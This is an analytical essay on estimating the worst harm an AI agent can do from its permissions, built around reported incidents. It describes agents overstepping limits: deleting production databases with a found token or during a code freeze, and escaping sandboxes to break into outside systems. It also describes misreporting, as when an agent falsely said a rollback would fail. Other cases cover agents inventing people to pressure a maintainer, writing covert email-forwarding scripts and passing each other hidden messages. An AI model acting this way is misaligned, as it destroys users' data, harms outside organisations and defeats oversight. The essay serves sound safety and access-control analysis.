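PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles, and Railway hosted its database. PocketOS founder Jer Crane gave a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab gave the other in a post for Railway four days later. The two accounts agree on the main events.

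On Friday 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tests changes. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a service's data. It needed a Railway token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request, and Railway's API deleted the production volume immediately. Crane says this took nine seconds.

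The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the instructions clearly didn't prevent the deletion.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

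Crane wrote that the deletion also destroyed the backups, because Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself. But Abdelwahab wrote that the request only made them "look unavailable" to the customer, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

The accounts also give different impressions of the wait. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and he suspected it might have no way to do it. In TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, a Railway representative said much of the delay came from a support engineer who thought somebody was already working on the ticket.

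The most important disagreement for access analysis is about tokens. Crane complained that nobody could restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS had one with the broadest scope, though he conceded that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* documentation supports him on environments, since a project token works in only one. But Crane seems to be right about operations. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a customer, dimau, later asked for a read-only token to give an agent, and the accepted answer was that Railway had none.

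A narrower token might not have saved the database. The token was meant for managing the domains of PocketOS's services. If those included the live service, PocketOS would have needed at least a project token for production, which might also have permitted deleting the production volume.

Railway has since announced in *Changelog #0288* that volume deletions through the API would take effect only after 48 hours, as they already did in the dashboard, and that customers could undo them until then. It also delayed the deletion of the backups.

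### Two analyses from the day before

Suppose an analyst had assessed the agent on 23 April. Crane doesn't list the access PocketOS gave the agent, so assume it had the code, a command line on a developer's machine and staging credentials.

If the analyst lists only the credentials that the company gave the agent, every entry will be correct, but the list will omit the Railway token. The listed credentials work only in staging, so the worst outcome would appear to be that the agent wrecks the staging environment and the local copy of the code. The team could rebuild both in a day or so, and the analyst would probably approve the agent.

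The other way is to list every credential the agent could read, including those in any file that the developer can open. A search of those files finds the Railway token, and the analyst asks Railway's settings or staff what the token permits. The closure then looks like this:

| Round | New effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Run commands as the developer | The company gave the agent a command line |
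| 1 | Read the Railway token | The developer can open the file |
| 2 | Send Railway any request the token permits | Railway accepts the token from whoever has it |
| 3 | Delete the production volume | An account token covers every project |
| 4 | Lose the volume's backups | Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them |

This analyst would conclude that the agent could destroy the production data and every recent backup without another person's decision. PocketOS could easily have removed the token from the machine or run the agent somewhere it couldn't read the file. Crane writes that the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

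The second analysis works only if the analyst checks the token's scope. An analyst who saw that the token was for domains and wrote "can change domains" would have expected, at worst, some websites to go offline for a few hours. The need to check is easier to see in hindsight, because on 23 April the token had a routine purpose and was in an unrelated file.

Even the careful version would have wrongly treated three months of data as permanently lost, since Railway later recovered it. That error is on the safe side, and PocketOS had no good reason to count on a recovery that Railway couldn't confirm for more than a day.

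Information Age reports that when critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it." That fairly describes what the company intended. But PocketOS let the agent run commands on a machine that held the token, so the agent used a channel its deployer had given it. The first premise of the bounding argument held, but the second would have failed for anyone who listed only the credentials PocketOS meant the agent to use.

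### Replit and AWS

The list can be wrong even if the agent never finds a hidden token. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with the coding agent from Replit, a development platform. According to SaaStr, after nine days the agent deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. This happened during a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing.

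Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent "in development" had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable (Fortune, 2025). This was possible because development and production had originally shared one database, according to a summary of Thom's Replit blog post, *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*. An analyst who listed it as the "development database" would have identified the right database but missed that it held live data.

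The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data. The Stack (2025) quotes Masad as saying that Replit had backups and a one-click restore. An analyst therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's claim that an action is or isn't reversible.

Masad announced that Replit would separate the two databases automatically. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database and the published app connects to the production one. Both get the database's address from a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which has a different value in each. An inventory that records only the setting's name would still not distinguish the two databases.

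The third case is disputed. The Financial Times reported that a system used by AWS customers went down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper's sources said Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". They also said AWS gave such tools the same permissions as the engineer using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval.

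Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about the interruption. Amazon called the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

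Whether Kiro or the engineer was at fault matters little for access analysis. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected". If Kiro worked through that role, as the newspaper's sources suggest, a list of the expected permissions would have understated the worst case. Amazon has since required peer review for production access, which reduces what one engineer can complete alone, with or without an agent.

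### How a correct list goes out of date

A list that was correct at the review can also be wrong a month later, often because somebody fixed an error. After the changes described earlier, the shop agent's `look_up_customer` takes the customer from the login and ignores any customer number the model supplies. Suppose a customer with two accounts complains that the agent can see only one of them, and a developer solves this by letting the model supply the customer number again. The agent can then fetch all 40,000 records, but the analyst's list still shows that it can fetch only one. Granting the agent more access in steps also makes the list outdated if the analyst counted only the starting permissions.

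The meaning of a permission can change too. The cloud company DigitalOcean (2025) announced a fix for its API, which had not been checking all the scopes that some requests should need, so some tokens could do more than their scopes suggested. The company first planned to apply the fix to every token, which would have broken some customers' programs, but then decided to let tokens created before the fix keep their old access. Once the fix is in place, two tokens with identical scopes may allow different things, so the analyst has to know when each one was created.

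Tools can also change after approval. The operator of an MCP server can replace a tool's code at any time, with or without updating the description. Ordinary updates also add functions. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) introduced commands for restoring a database to an earlier time and for switching a database cluster to a different primary server, which briefly interrupts connections. An agent that already had permission to use Railway's command-line program could run these commands after an update, but a list of the program's commands from August would not include them.

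However, people could already do these things by writing scripts for Railway's API, so an analyst who in August had listed everything the login permitted would still have had a correct list in September. Listing what a credential permits takes more time than listing the commands a program currently offers, but the list stays accurate for longer.

The same update let agents connect to Railway's MCP server through the user's existing command-line login. In April, Abdelwahab had described connecting through the browser, where the user picks which workspaces and projects the agent may access. An analyst who had recorded that choice as a limit would need to check whether it also applies to the new connection.

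An agent that works under an employee's account also inherits later changes to that account. If a support manager gets access to payroll, the manager's agent gets it too, even if nobody changes the agent's settings. Cloudflare, which runs network services, lets employees create account tokens only with permissions they already have. That check happens when the token is created, so the analyst should find out whether the token loses a permission when its creator does.

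Finally, a list can become outdated when users install new skills. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, studied OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's machine with full access to it. They connected it to real Gmail and Stripe accounts and tested attacks aimed at 12 harmful outcomes, including financial loss and deleted data. Across four models, the attacks succeeded in an average of 24.6% of cases without any tampering and 68.3% after malicious skills were installed. A skill can include scripts that run on the machine without the model inspecting them, so a careful model gives limited protection.

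OpenClaw already had full access to the machine, so the skills made harm more frequent without making the worst case worse. But if an agent has only a few narrow tools and its harness runs whatever scripts a new skill contains, installing one skill could give the agent the equivalent of a command line.

### Remedies and their gaps

Searching the developer's files for secrets would probably have found the PocketOS token. But Crane had created that token himself, and he didn't know how much it permitted. A search helps only if somebody then checks what each credential permits at the system that accepts it. It can also miss keys in unfamiliar formats and any that arrive later, for example in a file the agent downloads. Running the agent in a container with only the project's files leaves much less to search.

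**Short-lived credentials.** A token that expires after an hour is harmless if an agent finds it the next day, but an agent that finds it while it is valid may still have time for a deletion that takes nine seconds. Older credentials may also keep working after a company issues new ones. On 21 October 2026 Railway disclosed that an outsider might have read customers' stored settings, which often include passwords and keys, and it invalidated API and project tokens created before the incident. In *Railway's security incident*, a post for the database company Prisma, Datta (2026) warns customers that creating a new connection string doesn't disable the old one. Each string gives access to the whole database and can't be made read-only. The analyst should keep the old credential on the list until the system rejects it.

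An analyst can test a token's permissions by sending a request and seeing whether the system accepts it, instead of trusting the token's label. To test deletion safely, they can create an empty volume in the same account and try to delete it. If the request succeeds, the permission certainly exists, but a refusal is weaker evidence that it doesn't. In *Project Tokens scoped to production return HTTP 403 after earlier HTTP 200* (2026), a Railway customer describes creating a production token that worked on its first request. About two and a half hours later, Railway refused the same request from a new token with the same scope, and then from another. An analyst who had tested only one of the later tokens might have recorded that such tokens can't read the project's details. Testing also covers only the requests that somebody thought to try.

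**Repeating the analysis.** A fixed schedule leaves long periods when the list is wrong. Suppose changes to an agent's access happen at random, c times a week on average, and a review every w weeks corrects the list completely. The share of the time that the list is correct is

(1 − e^(−cw)) / (cw)

With one change every two weeks, c is 0.5. Weekly reviews would keep the list correct about 79% of the time, reviews every four weeks about 43%, and quarterly reviews about 15%. It is better to repeat the analysis whenever somebody edits a policy, updates a tool or installs a skill, and to delay the change until the analysis is finished. But some changes may go unreported, such as a developer saving a token to disk or another company changing the code on its server.

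Some agents also change themselves. OpenClaw updates its own memory and operating rules as it works, and reloads them in the next session. Wang and colleagues instructed it to wait for the owner's approval before editing these files. The share of malicious edits that got through fell from 87.0% to 5.0% on average, but the share of legitimate edits that got through also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2% depending on the model. The instruction didn't apply to skills.

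None of these remedies guarantees a complete list, so it helps to have limits that work whichever credential the agent finds. Crane wants providers to store backups away from the data they copy, and to make destructive requests require a confirmation that an agent can't complete itself, such as one by text message. Railway's 48-hour delay on volume deletions is one such limit, because it applies whichever token is used.

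It doesn't apply when someone with access to the database deletes the tables and leaves the volume in place. A later Railway customer, docrocket-mad, lost production data this way and had to ask Railway to look for a disaster backup (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The analyst should therefore check that a backup would survive both a command like this and a volume deletion.

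## False assurance about harm outside the agent's permissions

Even if the analyst has found every credential, checked what each one permits and repeated the analysis after every change, the agent may still cause harm that isn't on the list. A flaw in the software may let the agent get past the rules, which would make the first premise of the bounding argument false. Or a person or program may act on the agent's output with permissions that the list leaves out, which would make the fifth premise false.

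### Rules and the software that enforces them

A permission list describes the rules a system is supposed to enforce. Under the shop's list, the agent's container can connect only to the services behind five tools. That is true as long as the container and those services work as intended, but a flaw in any of them could give the agent a connection that nobody granted.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past rules of this kind while the company was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents ran commands in sandboxes that were meant to have no internet access. The sandboxes could reach an internal service for installing software packages, which had internet access so it could fetch them. OpenAI had tested and validated this arrangement, but the agents combined previously unknown flaws in the package service to reach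 the internet, then went on to the production servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained some private data there and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

An analyst listing the agents' permissions beforehand would have written that they could run code on an isolated computer and install packages. The worst outcome listed might have been a broken package service.

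Repairing the known flaws didn't restore the limit. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using the internet. After an outage in early July, the security team closed a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the package service, but by 8 July the agents had found another way out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

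Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The agents also had reduced safeguards and a task that called for breaking into software. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often an office agent would try something similar, although it is strong evidence of what capable agents can do.

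### When the internet was already open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other, and a misconfiguration gave the models access to the internet. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its public products.

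Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them only in July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

Claude got out without having to defeat a sandbox, because the list of channels was wrong, as it could have been at PocketOS. *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an employee of the security company Forescout, says, "The instructions described one set of boundaries while the technology enforced another."

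Correcting the list to include "can connect to the internet" would have helped less than one might expect, because nobody had given the models permission to use the three organisations' systems. The models got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. What an agent can do with an internet connection depends on how well other people have secured their computers and how good the agent is at finding weaknesses.

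The UK's AISI underestimated the harm even though it had the correct entry on its list. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve simulated hacking challenges in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which filter out misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world.

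Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). That percentage isn't a reliable rate because, according to AISI, the actions clustered into a few connected behaviours and later agents reused accounts an earlier one had left behind. Some prompts also contained mistakes that led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within its intended scope, but some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

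AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. The permission had stayed the same, but newer models could do more with it.

### A limit for a stated level of skill

A software boundary holds only against agents below some level of skill. Let k be the level that the analyst assumes, and let R(k) be the closure after adding one more rule, that the agent gets past every barrier that skill k is enough to defeat. A more skilled agent can do everything a less skilled one can, so

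if j ≤ k, then R(j) ⊆ R(k)

The worst outcome can therefore only stay the same or get worse as k rises. The claim "The shop agent can lose at most $2,000 a day" is incomplete until the analyst states what the agent must be unable to do for that limit to hold.

This example uses the shop agent after all five changes to its access. We assume that the payment system enforces the daily cap, that code in the tools restricts each call to the customer who wrote the ticket, and that the person who reviews refunds approves every one.

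| What the agent can defeat | Worst leak of customer data | Worst refund loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One customer's record, sent to the address on the account | $2,000 a day |
| The code in the tools | 40,000 records without dates of birth, sent to a stranger | $2,000 a day |
| The code in the tools and the payment system | Same | Everything in the account |

The cap would still hold if the tools had a flaw, because a separate system enforces it. The restriction to one customer would still hold too if the database also enforced it.

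No single scale exists for k, but the analyst can describe it by what the agent would have to do. Exploiting a published flaw in unpatched software takes little skill. Finding a new flaw takes more, and combining new flaws in several programs takes more still. Before July 2026, many companies might reasonably have assumed that no agent could combine new flaws in this way. That assumption no longer holds for the strongest models, and OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon.

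The model alone doesn't determine k. OpenAI found that agents using extremely high reasoning effort drove most of the Hugging Face incident. The agents also found ways to leave each other messages, although many were supposed to work separately. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and continued what others had started. Testing one agent for an hour could badly understate what hundreds can do in a week, so the assumed skill has to be the combined skill of all the agents that might find a way to cooperate.

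The analyst should write k next to the limit and revise both when the shop changes the model, lets it work for longer or runs more copies. A published case of a similar agent defeating a similar barrier is another reason to revise them. The harm an agent can cause with the same permissions can change with the model.

### Whether several barriers restore the limit

A defender of the bounding argument could reply that one flaw needn't matter if other barriers remain, and that an agent surrounded by nothing of value can't do much damage. There is some evidence for both claims. AISI's agents never broke out of their sandbox or attacked the institute's other systems. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. (OpenAI worked this out afterwards, when it knew what had happened, so the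 system might do worse against something unfamiliar.)

Extra barriers help most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two barriers fails in 1% of attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail in one attempt in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If half of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause, both fail in about 0.5% of attempts, or 50 times as often. An agent can also keep trying, so its chance of eventually getting past both barriers can be higher than either figure.

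It is easy to miss that several safeguards can fail for the same reason. OpenAI had tried to separate its agents from the internet and, in many runs, from one another, but the agents got around both restrictions through the same package service. Different companies' tests can also share a weakness. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that a Meta model broke into an outside company's systems after a misconfiguration by Irregular, a partner Anthropic had also used.

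To look for such causes, the analyst can assume that the agent fully controls one component, such as the package service, recompute the closure, and repeat this for every component. If no closure includes an intolerable outcome, the agent would need at least two separate failures to cause one. OpenAI has since built network controls with a similar aim, so that control of a single workload or supporting service shouldn't be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. Checking 20 components takes 20 analyses, and checking every pair takes another 190. But the agents in July combined several flaws, so a design that withstands any single failure is harder to defeat but may still fail against a sufficiently skilled agent.

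The claim about environments with nothing of value is weaker. Anthropic now thinks that advanced agents in a test range full of fictional companies "present a substantial threat on their own", since they can use their skills on whatever lies outside. It acknowledges that such a range may seem low-risk because nothing inside it is real. While the internet was open, AISI's sandbox couldn't protect the software maintainer, though it did protect AISI.

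An empty environment is much safer if it has no connection to outside systems. The coding agent described earlier works on a copy of public code in a container with no network access, so it can't attack an outside service unless it first breaks out of the container. Whether the container holds still depends on the agent's skill, but one barrier is easier to monitor and update than a dozen.

### People who follow an agent's advice

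Even if every barrier around an agent holds, someone else may do the damage by following its advice. In March 2026, an agent at Meta gave advice that led to a data exposure. Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* first reported the case for The Information, a Meta spokesperson confirmed it, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* summarises it. An engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question from a company forum, and the agent posted an answer there without authorisation. Another employee followed the advice, which ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes as flawed. For nearly two hours, unauthorised employees could access sensitive company and user data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said that nobody had misused user data.

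The agent only needed to be able to post on a forum to contribute to this. The employee supplied the permission that exposed the data. An analyst who considered only the agent's permissions would probably have recorded an embarrassing or unhelpful post as the worst outcome.

The analyst could include this harm by assuming that readers might do anything a message tells them to, but on a forum open to a whole company, that assumption covers too many possible actions to show which permission to remove. Protecting the action itself is more practical. If every change that exposes user data needs a second person's approval, the protection applies whether the idea came from an agent, a colleague or a mistaken memory.

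### Code that runs somewhere else

An agent may not have to convince anybody to run its code. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public registry of Python software, believing the registry was part of the simulation. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner that routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The agent obtained the company's credentials through the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems.

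Anthropic says that the agent didn't know this company existed. An analyst couldn't have named it beforehand either. At best, the list could have included the agent's ability to publish software, and the resulting harm depended on who happened to install it and what permissions their computers had.

The same thing can happen inside one computer. *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) describes security research in which coding agents stayed in their sandboxes, but trusted programs outside later ran what the agents had written.

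When someone else later runs a script the agent wrote, the delay makes any resulting harm hard to see in a record of the agent's actions. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that an OpenAI agent wrote scripts intended to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so it caused no leak. But if a developer had later run such a script from their own account, the script would have had the developer's permissions. The analyst should therefore treat every file the agent can write as a possible program, unless something prevents other people and systems from running it.

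### Persuasion

An agent may also be able to persuade the person who approves its requests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that compared how well AI systems and several groups of people persuade. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics, had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

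In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

The shop can't use these results to estimate how likely its finance clerk is to pay a false $5,000 claim. The participants were strangers giving away pennies from a bonus, while the clerk has procedures to follow and a job to lose. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the effect of AI on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would do little to protect the shop, since a clerk needs only a minute to make a payment.

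The experiments weaken the assumption that a careful reader will notice something wrong. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. At AISI, the maintainer refused the malicious code, but the institute warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that an AI held to roughly the length and speed of a debater's messages did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Without those limits, AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. The shop could go further and replace the free text in `write_note` with an order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. The agent could still enter a false amount, but it could not write an argument for it.

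### Small harms that add up

Some serious harms consist of actions that each look too minor to list. Suppose 600 customers a month ask the shop for a refund, and the agent wrongly tells one in 20 that they aren't entitled to it. If the average refund is $40, customers lose $1,200 a month, or $14,400 a year. The agent has only sent ordinary emails to the right people. The refund cap doesn't prevent this because the harm comes from refunds the shop didn't pay.

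If an analyst leaves out any harm smaller than a threshold t, and each action does harm d, the total harm exceeds t after more than t/d actions. For example, three wrongly refused refunds of $40 each add up to $120, which exceeds a threshold of $100.

OpenAI's outage in early July was partly a problem of this sort. The company attributes it to sustained, high-volume activity by many agents, which made the package service unavailable. Reviewing requests one at a time could easily miss that danger, even if it caught the unauthorised ones.

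Persuasion can accumulate as well. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that its real-world effect may depend on how often people talk with AI. A lasting shift of 1.9 points in one person's opinion hardly matters, but an agent that talks with millions of people could have political effects that aren't obvious from the permission "can send messages". Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that people have limited attention and may not spend 14 minutes on such a conversation without being paid.

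The analyst can catch some of these harms by listing totals as well as actions, as in the refund calculation. Other harms appear only when decisions are compared. If the agent refused refunds more often to customers who write poor English, each refusal might still look defensible. A list of permissions would not reveal that pattern, so the shop would have to sample the agent's decisions after deployment.

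### Where to stop listing

Listing other people's actions is most useful when the agent has few readers and their permissions are known. The shop's finance clerk can currently pay any amount, so a false note could lead the clerk to empty the account. If the payment system required a second signature for anything above $3,000 a day, the most the shop could lose through the clerk and `issue_refund` together would be $5,000 a day, even if the clerk believed every note.

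As the audience grows, the entries become less specific:

| Who acts on the output | What the analyst can list | What the entry is good for |
|---|---|---|
| The finance clerk | The payments the clerk can make | Setting a limit on those payments |
| Staff and agents who read case notes | Each reader's permissions | Finding the few with dangerous ones |
| Every employee on a company forum | Almost anything the company can do | Deciding which actions need a second approval |
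| Anyone who installs public software | Nothing specific | Deciding whether the agent should be able to publish at all |

The analyst can reasonably stop tracing harm where the agent's output reaches people or systems that the organisation can neither identify nor control. They should keep that entry and mark it "no known limit", because leaving it out would make the worst case look smaller than it is. Tracing hypothetical effects any further won't help the organisation decide whether to close the channel, have someone check what goes through it, or accept a risk it can't quantify.
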